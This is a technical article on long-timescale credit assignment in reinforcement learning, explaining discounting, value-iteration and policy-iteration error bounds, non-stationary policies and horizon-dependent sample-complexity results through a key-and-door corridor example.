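# Long-Timescale Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning: Discounting, Error Bounds and Hierarchical Methods

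## Rewards, discounting and credit assignment in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions by acting and receiving numerical rewards. These rewards are its only feedback. They don't identify the correct action, and they may arrive long after the actions that led to them. Temporal credit assignment is the problem of determining how much each past action contributed to a later reward.

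Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the credit assignment problem to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to divide the credit for one success among the many decisions behind it. The term "temporal credit assignment" comes from Sutton's 1984 doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*. Most of the vocabulary has been stable for decades. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, sets it out, and Bista's newer textbook of the same title (2026) still teaches the same framework, with delayed consequences as a recurring theme.

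### States, policies and values

In one example task, an agent starts at one end of a long corridor with a key at its feet. It has to pick up the key, walk to the far end and open a locked door, which it reaches and opens 500 steps after taking the key. Opening the door earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one complete attempt at the task). Every other step earns 0.

At each time step t, the agent is in a state Sₜ and chooses an action Aₜ. The environment then returns a reward Rₜ₊₁ and a new state Sₜ₊₁. In the corridor, the state consists of the agent's position and whether it holds the key, and the actions are stepping left, stepping right, picking up and opening. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) that the agent chooses action a in state s.

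This formal setting is a Markov decision process, meaning that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. Here, the state must include more than the agent's position, because the door opens only if the agent has the key.

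Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding the agent for a subgoal such as picking up the key. They argue that a chess program should be rewarded for winning, not for capturing pieces, because it might otherwise learn to capture pieces and lose the game. A reward that follows this advice matches what the designer wants, but it arrives long after many of the actions that earned it.

The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, usually with later rewards counting for less. The value function v(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, and q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An action that earns no immediate reward can still have a high value. For example, picking up the key earns no reward, but it is the most valuable action available at that end of the corridor.

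### Discounting and the effective horizon

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. The discounted return is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

One reason to discount is to keep this sum finite. Without discounting, an agent that earns 1 on every step forever and an agent that earns 2 both have infinite returns, so their returns can't show which is better. With γ below 1, a constant reward of 1 adds up to 1/(1−γ). Researchers call this quantity the effective horizon and treat it as roughly the number of steps ahead a discounted agent considers.

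Tasks that always end do not need discounting for this purpose, and Sutton and Barto allow γ = 1 for them. But discounting still changes what the agent learns. Without it, opening the door after 500 steps earns the same return of 1 as opening it after 5,000, so the agent has no incentive to open it sooner.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon 1/(1−γ) | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Weight of a reward 500 steps away |
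|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.003% | effectively zero |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 90% | 61% |

Discounting reduces a reward's weight smoothly and exponentially with delay, with no cut-off at the effective horizon. A reward exactly one horizon away keeps a little over a third of its weight, and a reward a few horizons away keeps almost none. At γ = 0.99, the door is five horizons from the key, so a reward at the door has a weight of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, when the agent is at the key.

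If the agent will walk straight to the door once it has the key, picking up the key has a value of 0.0066 and never picking it up has a value of 0. An agent whose value estimates are off by 0.01 may therefore rank the two actions in the wrong order. At γ = 0.999, the difference between the two values is 0.61.

Raising γ therefore looks like the obvious remedy. The cost shows up in the Bellman equation, which links the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it. The return satisfies Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, and taking expectations on both sides gives

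v(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γv(s′)]

where p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ with reward r, and the second sum runs over all such pairs. For the agent walking down the corridor with the key, the equation is very simple: each state is worth γ times the next one, and the last state, where the agent opens the door, is worth 1.

The equation can also be used to calculate the values, by starting with arbitrary values for all states and repeatedly replacing them with the results of the right-hand side. Pignatelli and colleagues describe this operation as a γ-contraction, which means that each pass multiplies the largest error in any state by at most γ. Any γ below 1 therefore guarantees convergence to the true values, but convergence can be much slower when γ is close to 1. Halving the largest error takes at most 7 passes at γ = 0.9, 69 at γ = 0.99 and 693 at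 γ = 0.999. At γ = 1 the guarantee no longer holds, although the values can still converge in tasks that always end. For a related reason, bounds on the resulting policy's performance loosen as γ approaches 1.

### Three learning targets

Calculating with the Bellman equation requires the probabilities p, which a learning agent usually does not know. It has only its own experience. So it keeps an estimate V(s) for each state and, after visiting a state, moves the estimate some way towards a target:

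V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α [target − V(Sₜ)]

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. What matters for long delays is the choice of target.

Monte Carlo methods use the full observed return. They wait for the episode to end, at time T, and then use what actually happened:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γᵀ⁻ᵗ⁻¹R_T

Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait. Its one-step target consists of one observed reward plus the current estimate for the next state:

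Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁)

Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) contrasts it with conventional methods, which assign credit using the difference between predicted and actual outcomes.

The n-step return lies in between, with n observed rewards followed by one estimate:

Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(Sₜ₊ₙ)

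Setting n to 1 gives the one-step target, and an n that reaches the end of the episode gives the full return.

If all estimates in the corridor start at zero, the first time the agent reaches the door, a one-step method changes only the estimate for the last state, because every earlier state led to another state with an estimate of zero. On the next success, the change reaches one state further back. If the agent repeats the same path and learns from each step once, in order, it needs about 500 successes before the reward affects the estimate at the key. A 10-step method needs about 50, and a method that uses the full return needs only one. Sutton and Barto illustrate the same effect on a small grid, where after one successful path the one-step method strengthens only the final action and the 10-step method strengthens the last ten.

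The full return has high variance in long tasks because it includes the effects of everything random that happens between the key and the door, such as slips, exploratory moves and detours. Two episodes that begin with the same good action can end very differently, and the longer the delay, the more of this noise the target contains. The agent therefore has to average over many episodes to see the effect of one action.

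One-step targets have low variance because they contain the randomness of only one step, but they are biased as long as V is wrong. After the first success in the corridor, the one-step target for picking up the key stays at zero until updates have carried the reward information back through the corridor. If the policy is fixed and each state has its own table entry, this bias fades because TD learning converges to the true values under suitable step sizes.

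Bootstrapping introduces bias but also has an advantage, which Sutton and Barto illustrate with a data set of eight episodes. State B appears in all eight, six of which end with a reward of 1 and two with 0. State A appears in one of the episodes that end with 0, where it leads to B without reward. Monte Carlo estimates A's value as 0, the only return observed after A. TD estimates it as 3/4, because A led to B and B's estimated value is 3/4. If the process is Markov, the TD estimate should predict future episodes better, because it draws on all eight episodes rather than one.

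In Sutton and Barto's simulations of a five-state random walk, TD learning had consistently lower error than Monte Carlo, averaged over 100 runs. On a 19-state version, n-step TD methods with intermediate values of n did best over the first ten episodes. Both problems are very small, so the results are little guide to which n suits a 500-step delay. Sutton and Barto also note that no one had proved that either TD or Monte Carlo learns faster in general.

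Theory bounds the bias of an n-step target. The worst error of the expected target is at most γⁿ times the worst error in V. At γ = 0.99, a one-step target may retain 99% of the worst error, while a 100-step target retains at most 37%. A larger n reduces bias but includes more random steps in the target. A long delay before the reward worsens this tradeoff, because short targets need many updates to carry the reward back and long targets accumulate more noise.

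### Credit assignment, exploration and memory

An agent that never learns to open the door may have failed for reasons unconnected with credit assignment. It may never have opened the door at all. An agent that steps left or right at random needs around 250,000 moves on average to cross 500 cells, even if it happens to start with the key. Finding a successful sequence is the exploration problem. Tavakoli, in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, draws the line where most researchers do: exploration concerns the discovery of useful experience, and credit assignment concerns making use of it. (Structural credit assignment, the other half of that title, concerns which internal components of the agent deserve the credit, and is a separate matter.)

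The two effects are harder to distinguish in experiments than in theory, and Pignatelli and colleagues observe that researchers often separate them only qualitatively. As evidence that credit assignment can fail by itself, they cite studies in which common algorithms struggled to learn from the few successes in their data. Replaying those successes more often helped. They consider it an open question how many successes an algorithm needs before it starts to improve.

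Credit assignment is also often confused with memory. If the agent can see whether it is holding the key, it needs no memory at the door, but the reward still comes 500 steps after the decisive action, so credit assignment is as hard as before. Suppose instead that the agent already has the key, a coloured sign at the start shows which of two doors is the right one, and the corridor to them offers no choices. The agent must remember the colour for 500 steps, but the action that decides the reward is the last one, and the reward follows immediately. This version tests memory over a long delay but hardly tests credit assignment over actions. Formally, the agent's observation no longer contains the full state, so a good policy has to depend on the history of observations. A benchmark with long episodes can test either ability or both, so episode length alone does not show which it tests.

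Even when exploration and memory are not a problem, delay comes in two forms. In the key-and-door task, the early action leads to reward only if the agent also acts correctly later. In other tasks, the early action settles the outcome and later actions have no effect, as if a moving walkway carried the agent from the key to the door. The agent then has to learn to ignore hundreds of irrelevant decisions. Methods that rely on closeness in time are poorly suited to this. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that if the agent picks up the key and then wanders for hundreds of steps before reaching the door, such methods give the pointless steps more credit than picking up the key, simply because they came later.

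Tasks like the corridor raise two questions. The first is why long delays are so hard, and how much of the difficulty lies in the mathematics rather than in particular algorithms. The second is whether hierarchy helps. An agent with multi-step behaviours, known as options, could choose "fetch the key" and then "open the door", making two decisions where the ordinary agent makes 501. It is much less clear whether this makes the learning problem easier or only moves the difficulty into learning the two behaviours.

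## Why performance guarantees weaken as the discount factor approaches one

The classical performance guarantee in reinforcement learning covers algorithms that improve their value estimates over many iterations and make some error at each one. If that error never exceeds ε in any state, the policy that eventually results loses at most

2γε/(1−γ)²

compared with the best possible policy. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), enters this bound squared, so a horizon ten times longer makes the bound roughly a hundred times larger. The two factors of the horizon have different causes, and researchers have found ways to remove one of them.

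The bound applies to two algorithms. Value iteration resembles the earlier calculation with the Bellman equation, except that it assumes the best action in each state instead of averaging over a policy's actions:

vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γvₖ(s′)]

A policy is "greedy" for the estimates vₖ if it picks the maximising action in every state. Policy iteration estimates the value function of its current policy, switches to the policy that is greedy for those estimates, and repeats.

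Without errors, both algorithms lead to an optimal policy. In a large problem, the agent can't store a separate value for each state, so it fits a function, such as a neural network, to the new values, and the fit is never perfect. The approximation error ε is the largest error this causes in any state in any one iteration. The loss in a state s is v\*(s) − v(s), where v\* is the value function of an optimal policy and v is the value function of the policy the agent follows.

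### Errors accumulate in the value function

Let Eₖ be the largest difference between vₖ and v\* in any state. An exact pass of value iteration multiplies this error by at most γ, and the imperfect fit then adds up to ε:

Eₖ₊₁ ≤ γEₖ + ε

After many iterations the starting values no longer matter, and the remaining error is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ), where ε is the most error one iteration can add. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 100ε. When the error is that large, an iteration may remove only 1% of it, which is ε, and add ε back. At γ = 0.999 an iteration may remove only 0.1% of the error, so the error can grow to 1,000ε before the amount removed equals the amount added.

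### A greedy policy repeats its mistakes

If the value estimates are off by the same amount in every state, the greedy policy is still optimal, as *Analysis of Value Iteration Through Absolute Probability Sequences* (2025) points out. Errors do harm when they differ between states, because the agent may then overestimate the state that a bad action leads to and underestimate the state that the best action leads to. If every estimate is within E of the true value, these two errors can make the agent choose an action whose true value is up to 2γE below that of the best action.

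That is the cost of choosing the bad action once and acting optimally ever after. But the policy makes the same choice every time the agent is in that state. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, accounted for this repetition with a short argument. Let L be the loss in the state where it is greatest. The first action costs at most 2γE, and one step later the agent is in a state where the loss is again at most L. Therefore

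L ≤ 2γE + γL, and so L ≤ 2γE/(1−γ)

In other words, the agent does no worse than if it lost about twice the error in its values at every step.

Suppose the agent in the corridor holds the key, γ is 0.99, and stepping right would bring it to the reward 100 steps later. Stepping right is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.366. Stepping left once and then turning back delays the reward by two steps and reduces the return by only 0.007. Errors of 0.0037 in opposite directions in the value estimates of the two neighbouring states are enough to make the agent step left. If it steps right again in the next state, it repeats these two steps forever and never reaches the door. It loses the full 0.366, about 50 times the loss from a single wrong step. Singh and Yee's bound on the loss is 0.73 here, twice the actual figure, because this agent makes its mistake only on every second step.

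Substituting the accumulated error ε/(1−γ) for E gives the classical bound, 2γε/(1−γ)². *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration* (Munos, 2007) gives the whole proof in a few lines.

Policy iteration gives the same bound, with the two steps of the argument in the opposite order. It evaluates each policy afresh, so errors in the values do not build up from one iteration to the next. But a policy that is greedy for estimates with an error of ε can lose 2γε at every step, which adds as much as 2γε/(1−γ) to the total loss. Each iteration multiplies the previous loss by at most γ and can add this amount again, so losses build up across iterations as the errors did in value iteration.

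### How large the bound becomes

The table shows both factors and their product. The last two columns apply to rewards between 0 and 1. No policy can then lose more than 1/(1−γ), the largest possible value, so the bound is informative only when it is below that.

| γ | Largest error in the values | Multiplied by the greedy policy | Bound on the loss | Largest informative ε | The same ε as a share of the largest possible value |
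|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10ε | × 18 | 180ε | 0.056 | 0.56% |
| 0.99 | 100ε | × 198 | 19,800ε | 0.0051 | 0.0051% |
| 0.999 | 1,000ε | × 1,998 | 1,998,000ε | 0.0005 | 0.00005% |

The bound on the loss overstates the deterioration, because the largest possible value also grows with the horizon. A loss of 5 is half of the largest possible value at γ = 0.9 but only 0.5% of it at γ = 0.999. As a share of the largest possible value, the loss is at most 2γε/(1−γ), which grows linearly with the horizon rather than quadratically.

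This assumes that ε stays the same size while the values grow, but a function fitted to values a hundred times larger may well make larger errors. If ε is a fixed share of the largest possible value, both sides of the bound scale together and the multiplier is again 19,800 or 1,998,000.

A bound stated as a percentage can mislead for the same reason. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) applies Singh and Yee's bound at γ = 0.99 and concludes that a 1% error in the estimated values produces at most a 198% error in the policy's value, which it calls "pessimistic but finite". If both percentages are relative to the largest possible value and rewards are never negative, the error in the policy's value cannot exceed 100% anyway, so the bound adds no information.

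Singh and Yee also warn that a small loss does not always mean the agent nearly succeeded. In the corridor at γ = 0.99, an agent that never picks up the key fails completely but loses only 0.0066. For the classical bound to rule out this failure, ε must be below 0.0066/19,800, or about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷. At γ = 0.999 the loss rises to 0.61, but the bound is also about a hundred times looser, so ε must be below 3.0 × 10⁻⁷. Even at the most favourable discount factor for this task, about 0.996, ε must be below about 10⁻⁶, so raising γ does almost nothing to make this guarantee easier to obtain.

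### A chain that reaches the bound

For these algorithms, nobody can improve the bound without assuming something more about the errors or the problem, although many researchers think it is too cautious because the numbers are so large. Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis showed this for policy iteration in *Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (1996), with an example in which the loss comes arbitrarily close to the bound. Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the same example works for value iteration.

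The example is a chain of states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In state 1 the agent stays where it is and receives a reward of 0. In any other state i it can move to state i−1 for a reward of 0, or stay and incur a penalty of 2ε(γ−γⁱ)/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 the penalty is 1.8ε in state 2 and 3.42ε in state 3, and it approaches 18ε as i increases. The agent should therefore move in every state except state 1, which gives every state an optimal value of 0.

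Value iteration starts with the correct values. At iteration k, the fitted function is too low by ε in state k, too high by ε in state k+1, and accurate everywhere else. At γ = 0.9, the estimates develop as follows.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After iteration 1 | −ε | +ε | 0 | 0 |
| After iteration 2 | −0.9ε | −1.9ε | +1.9ε | 0 |
| After iteration 3 | −0.81ε | −0.81ε | −2.71ε | +2.71ε |

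After iteration 2, moving from state 3 to state 2 appears to be worth 0.9 × (−1.9ε) = −1.71ε. Staying in state 3 appears to be worth −3.42ε + 0.9 × 1.9ε, which is also −1.71ε. Because the two actions tie, a greedy policy may stay. If it does, it incurs a penalty of 3.42ε at every step forever, and its loss is 3.42ε/(1−0.9) = 34.2ε. Slightly smaller penalties would make staying look strictly better and leave the loss almost unchanged.

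At each iteration the trap moves one state along the chain and the loss grows, from 18ε after the first iteration to 34.2ε after the second and 48.8ε after the third. After 22 iterations it is 162ε, or 90% of the bound of 180ε.

For this to happen, the errors have to be as large as ε allows, have opposite signs in two neighbouring states, and move along the chain in step with the algorithm. There is no particular reason to expect the errors of a fitted function to follow this pattern. The chain therefore proves that no better guarantee can be derived from ε alone, but it is not evidence that ordinary losses come close to the bound.

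### Cycling through recent policies

Most of the loss in the chain comes from repeating the same suboptimal action, which the agent can avoid by alternating between the last two policies. After two iterations, the newest policy stays in state 3, while the previous one stays in state 2 but moves from state 3 to state 2. Suppose the agent starts in state 3 and follows the newest policy first. It stays there for one step, losing 3.42ε, then moves to state 2 under the older policy and to state 1 under the newest. Its total loss is 3.42ε, compared with 34.2ε if it always followed the newest policy.

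Scherrer and Lesner proved that this helps in general. Their agent takes its first action from the newest policy, its second from the one before, and so on through the last m policies, after which it starts again with the newest. Such a policy is non-stationary, meaning that its choice depends on the time as well as the state. In the limit, its loss is at most

2γε/((1−γ)(1−γᵐ))

With m = 1 this is the classical bound. At γ = 0.99, cycling through 10 policies lowers the bound from 19,800ε to about 2,071ε, and cycling through 100 lowers it to about 312ε. Adding more policies helps little after that, because the bound can't fall below 198ε. Scherrer and Lesner suggest making m roughly equal to the effective horizon, which keeps the bound at or below about 3.16γε/(1−γ).

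The result is surprising because every problem of this kind has a stationary optimal policy. It arises because value iteration computes each new set of values from the previous set, using a new greedy policy each time. The newest values are therefore a fairly accurate estimate of the return for an agent that follows the newest policy for one step, the previous policy for the next step, and so on backwards. They can be much less accurate for an agent that follows the newest policy forever.

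*Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies* (Lesner and Scherrer, 2013) considers a designer who ignores all rewards after some distant time T. The best action then depends on how much time is left, so the solution consists of a different policy for each step. Errors of ε at each stage of the calculation reduce the return by at most 2ε(1−γᵀ)/(1−γ), plus a small amount for the ignored rewards. The horizon factor 1/(1−γ) appears only once in this bound because no policy is used long enough to repeat its mistake indefinitely.

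An earlier note, *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer, 2012), compares finding a near-optimal policy with the apparently simpler task of estimating the value of one fixed policy. When errors are measured by the difference between their highest and lowest values across states, the error bound for a near-optimal non-stationary policy is γε/(1−γ), slightly better than the ε/(1−γ) for evaluating a fixed policy. The bound for a near-optimal stationary policy is γε/(1−γ)².

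The improved bound is also tight for these algorithms. Lesner and Scherrer proved this with a modified chain, in which the wrong action incurs a penalty and moves the agent m−1 states further from state 1. The next m−1 policies choose the correct action, which returns the agent to the same state just as the faulty policy is applied again. The penalty therefore recurs every m steps instead of every step, which produces the term 1−γᵐ.

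With value iteration, the method changes only the output, and the agent keeps the last m policies instead of just the newest. Policy iteration needs a larger change, since it has to evaluate the whole cycle of policies at each iteration. Both versions need more memory. At γ = 0.999, an agent might have to store a thousand neural-network policies.

*Policy Search* (2013) described non-stationary policies as the only known way to avoid the squared horizon in approximate dynamic programming, the family that includes value and policy iteration. *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in qπ-realizable MDPs* (Weisz et al., 2022) then introduced a version of policy iteration that produces a single stationary policy and whose error grows only in proportion to the horizon. Like the use of non-stationary policies, this method multiplies the memory requirement by the horizon,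 and its guarantee assumes that a linear function can approximate the action values of every stationary policy well. One of the two factors of the horizon thus comes from how the standard algorithms turn values into policies. The other remains, and the paper describes this linear dependence as optimal.

### Bounds based on average error

All of these bounds depend on the error in the single worst state. This suits the mathematics of the Bellman equation, but standard fitting methods, including neural networks, minimise the average error over the training data, which can be small even when the error in some rare state is very large. Szepesvári and Munos (2005), in *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling Based Fitted Value Iteration*, call requiring a good fit in every state "both unrealistic and unnecessary".

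Munos had already derived bounds based on average squared error for policy iteration in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration* (2003), and his 2007 paper did the same for value iteration. In the simplest version of the 2007 result, ε stands for the average absolute error over the training distribution, and the average loss is at most

2γCε/(1−γ)²

The concentration coefficient C accounts for the agent reaching states that were rare in training. For each number of steps m, Munos divides the probability that the agent is in a given state after m steps by that state's share of the training data, and takes the largest such ratio over all states and all sequences of m policies. C is a weighted average of these largest ratios, with most of the weight on values of m up to a few effective horizons. If the training data cover N states evenly, C ranges from 1, when every action leads to a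 uniformly random state, to N, when some policy sends the agent from every state to the same one.

Munos illustrates the difference with a row of N states that has a reward of 1 at each end. The agent steps left or right, and each step succeeds 90% of the time. Munos fits a straight line to the values. In the first iteration, the line with the smallest worst-case error is flat at ½ and is off by ½ in every state, however long the row is. The line with the smallest average error is flat at 0, and its average error is 2/N, or 0.002 in a row of 1,000 states. Munos shows that C stays below a limit that does not depend on N, so the averaged bound shrinks as the row gets longer, while the classical bound does not.

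Averaging leaves the squared horizon in the bound, and C can also grow with the horizon, because an agent that looks further ahead has more time to concentrate its visits in a few states. In this example, Munos's formula bounds C by about 18 at γ = 0.9 and about 180 at γ = 0.99.

His numerical experiment concerns when to replace an ageing product such as a car. The running cost jumps at certain points, and a smooth function can't match a jump, so the worst-case error stays at 12.4 however much data and detail the designer adds. With 2,000 sample points and 40 basis functions, the average error multiplied by C is 0.055. Multiplying these two figures by 2γ/(1−γ)² gives a classical bound on the loss of about 93, more than the replacement cost of 50, and an averaged bound of about 0.4. However, the experiment used γ = 0.6, an effective horizon of 2.5 steps, so it is a poor guide to problems with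 long delays.

Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári (2010), in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, refined these results. They replaced the worst ratio between the agent's visits and the training data with an average over the data, so that a rare state with an extreme ratio counts for less. For N evenly covered states, this lowers the largest possible ratio from N to √N, or to about 32 in a chain of 1,000 states. They also showed that errors in early iterations matter exponentially less than errors in late ones, and they recommend saving data and computing power for the last iterations. This helps less at long horizons, because the weight of an error shrinks by a factor of γ per iteration. At γ = 0.99, an error made 100 iterations ago still has 37% of the weight of a new one.

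The guarantee also depends on which states the average emphasises. In *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration*, Van Roy (2005) studied agents that group states and assign each group one value. The guarantee improves if the fit gives more weight to states that the resulting policy visits more often. One-step TD learning does this automatically, because the agent updates the states it passes through.

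### Applying the bound in practice

The classical bound allows for policies that keep changing forever, as in the chain, where the trap keeps moving. Munos notes that the estimates in value iteration sometimes converge in experiments, though theory does not guarantee it, and that the multiplier of ε then falls to 2/(1−γ), which at γ = 0.99 is 200 instead of 19,800. Bertsekas (2018), in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes a similar improvement in the bound for policy iteration. He adds that the bounds are often conservative in experiments, where a few iterations usually bring most of the eventual improvement.

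Designers also rarely know ε. Singh and Yee's bound, for instance, depends on the distance to the optimal values, which nobody can measure without already knowing those values. Designers can instead measure the Bellman residual, the largest change that one more pass would make to the estimates. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (2025) proves that if each pass of value iteration has an error of at most δ, the measured residual eventually falls to 2(1+γ)δ/(1−γ) or less, which is 398δ at γ = 0.99. This bound contains only one factor of the horizon. In an ordinary decision process, however, converting the residual into a bound on the loss multiplies it by a further 2/(1−γ), so the bound on the loss still grows with the square of the horizon.

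Raising γ weakens the guarantee but does not necessarily make the agent perform worse, because the bound only limits how bad performance can be. Experiments are needed to find out how much errors build up in a deep network.

The bound is also useful only if ε is small. Singh and Yee acknowledged that theory gave little assurance that learning algorithms would find good approximations, and they cited informal reports that finding them was difficult in practice. An agent that learns from experience needs more data as the horizon grows. In the setting of *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the amount grows as the cube of the horizon.

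## How much data a longer horizon requires in theory

An agent that learns from samples makes errors because it has seen too little, and it can reduce them by collecting more data. In a discounted problem with rewards between 0 and 1, the number of samples it needs grows as

SA/((1−γ)³ε²)

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions in each state and ε is now the target accuracy, meaning the largest loss in any state that the designer will accept. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. It is a minimax result: even the best possible algorithm needs about this many samples on the hardest problem of that size.

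The effective horizon is cubed in this formula. Yet under assumptions that look just as natural, researchers have proved that the number of episodes an agent needs does not depend on the horizon. Most of the apparent conflict comes from differences in how researchers measure accuracy and count data.

### Two nearly identical problems

The formula applies to a learner with a simulator that can sample the next state for any state and action. This removes the exploration problem, so the only question is how much data the learner needs.

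Azar and colleagues proved the lower bound in 2013. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, explain it with a problem that has two states and one action, so the learner only needs to estimate a value. In state 1, the agent earns 1 at every step. It stays there with probability p and otherwise moves permanently to state 2, where it earns nothing. The value of state 1 is therefore 1/(1−γp).

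At γ = 0.99, state 1 has a value of 75 if the chance of dropping out is 0.337% per step, and 77.1 if it is 0.300%. A learner that must estimate the value to within 1 has to tell these cases apart, and each sample shows only whether the agent stayed. In 10,000 samples, the expected numbers of drops are about 34 and 30, but chance typically shifts the count by about 6. In 100,000 samples, the expected numbers are 337 and 300, and the typical shift is about 18.

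The value is this sensitive because a small change in the drop-out probability affects every later step. A difference of ε in value corresponds to a difference of only about (1−γ)²ε in probability. Halving the difference the learner must detect quadruples the number of samples, so this alone would make the requirement grow with the fourth power of the horizon. But drops are rare, with a probability of roughly 1−γ, and the count of a rare event fluctuates less, which removes one power of the horizon. The number of samples required therefore scales as 1/((1−γ)³ε²).

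The full construction has S−1 rewarding states with A actions each. In each of these states, one action is slightly more likely than the others to keep the agent there. To find it, the learner has to sample every action in every rewarding state about this often, which gives the factor SA.

A simple method matches the lower bound. It samples every state-action pair equally often, uses the observed transition frequencies as a model of the environment and computes the best policy for that model. Azar and colleagues proved this only for data sets larger than about S²A/(1−γ)². Later proofs removed the restriction, including one by Chen and colleagues that holds for every target error up to the largest possible value.

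They also prove that TD learning reaches the same rate, without the factor A, when it evaluates a fixed policy. A rough analysis assumes that every sample may be as misleading as the range of values allows, and its bound on the data required grows with the fourth power of the horizon. The sharper analysis gives the cube, because the random surprises along a path together make up the variance of a single return, so they cannot all be large. Bootstrapping therefore does not in itself waste data over long horizons, at least when a simulator supplies a fresh sample for every state at each iteration. However, standard forms of Q-learning, which bootstraps to find the best actions, fall short of the optimal rate in some regimes.

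### Absolute and relative accuracy

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the data requirement by 1,000 if ε stays the same. If the designer instead accepts a loss ε equal to a fixed share of the largest possible value, ε grows in proportion to the horizon. Because the formula divides by ε², this cancels two of the three factors of ten, and the requirement grows only tenfold.

| γ | Samples per state-action pair for a loss of at most 0.1 | Samples per state-action pair for a loss of at most 1% of the largest value |
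|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 million | 1 million |
| 0.999 | 100 billion | 10 million |

These figures ignore constants and logarithms, so only their growth is meaningful.

An error target set as a fixed share of the largest possible value is reasonable if the agent can earn a reward at every step. In the corridor, however, the agent earns a single reward of 1, whatever γ is. At γ = 0.999, 1% of the largest possible value is 10, ten times what the agent can earn. The middle column overstates the data the corridor needs, because it allows for problems whose returns vary by hundreds. The corridor fits better into a third setting, in which the total reward of an episode never exceeds 1.

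### Jiang and Agarwal's conjecture

In this setting, episodes have a fixed length H and rewards are usually not discounted. Some early bounds on the number of episodes needed hardly depended on H, even though long tasks are commonly thought to be hard. In *Open Problem* (2018), Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal suspected that technical assumptions had hidden the difficulty, and asked whether anyone could drop those assumptions and prove a lower bound that depends on H.

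The disputed assumption was that no single reward exceeds 1/H. This keeps the total at most 1, but it also prevents any one step from earning a large reward. In a corridor of 501 steps, for example, opening the door could earn no more than 0.002. Jiang and Agarwal argued for limiting only the total, so that one late reward can be worth the full 1. Later papers credit them with conjecturing that the number of episodes required then grows polynomially with H.

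Wang and colleagues refuted the conjecture in 2020 for tabular problems, in which the learner treats every state separately. With few states and actions, the number of episodes grows only with a power of log H. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) summarises the proof. Data from one policy can help to evaluate others, so the number of episodes needed to evaluate a set of policies grows only with the logarithm of the set's size. Wang and colleagues laid a fine grid over all possible environments and used the optimal policies for every environment on the grid. A longer horizon requires a finer grid, but the number of policies grows only as a power of H, so its logarithm grows in proportion to log H.

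The result makes sense partly because a longer episode contains more data. If the environment behaves the same way at every step, an episode of 1,000 steps provides 1,000 samples from the same transition probabilities. The limit on the total reward also limits how much returns can vary.

The number of steps still depends on the horizon. The best known leading term is SA/ε² episodes of H steps each, or SAH/ε² steps in total, which is the same linear growth in H as in the right-hand column of the table. If every step can earn up to 1 and the accuracy is absolute, the number of episodes grows as H². *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) makes this conversion for a related problem, in which the agent explores before it knows the reward. Since each episode has H steps, the number of steps again grows as H³.

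The requirement is cubic in the horizon only if the transition probabilities are the same at every step. If they can change, the learner must estimate a separate table for each of the H steps, and Chen and colleagues give a requirement of SAH⁴/ε² simulator samples.

### Removing the last logarithm

Zhang, Ji and Du (2021) gave a computationally efficient algorithm, but the number of episodes it needs still depends on the logarithm of the horizon H. Li and colleagues then removed the dependence on H completely, but their algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the number of states. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2022) reduced this growth to polynomial. The newest result, from *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also has the best possible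 leading term in its regret bound.

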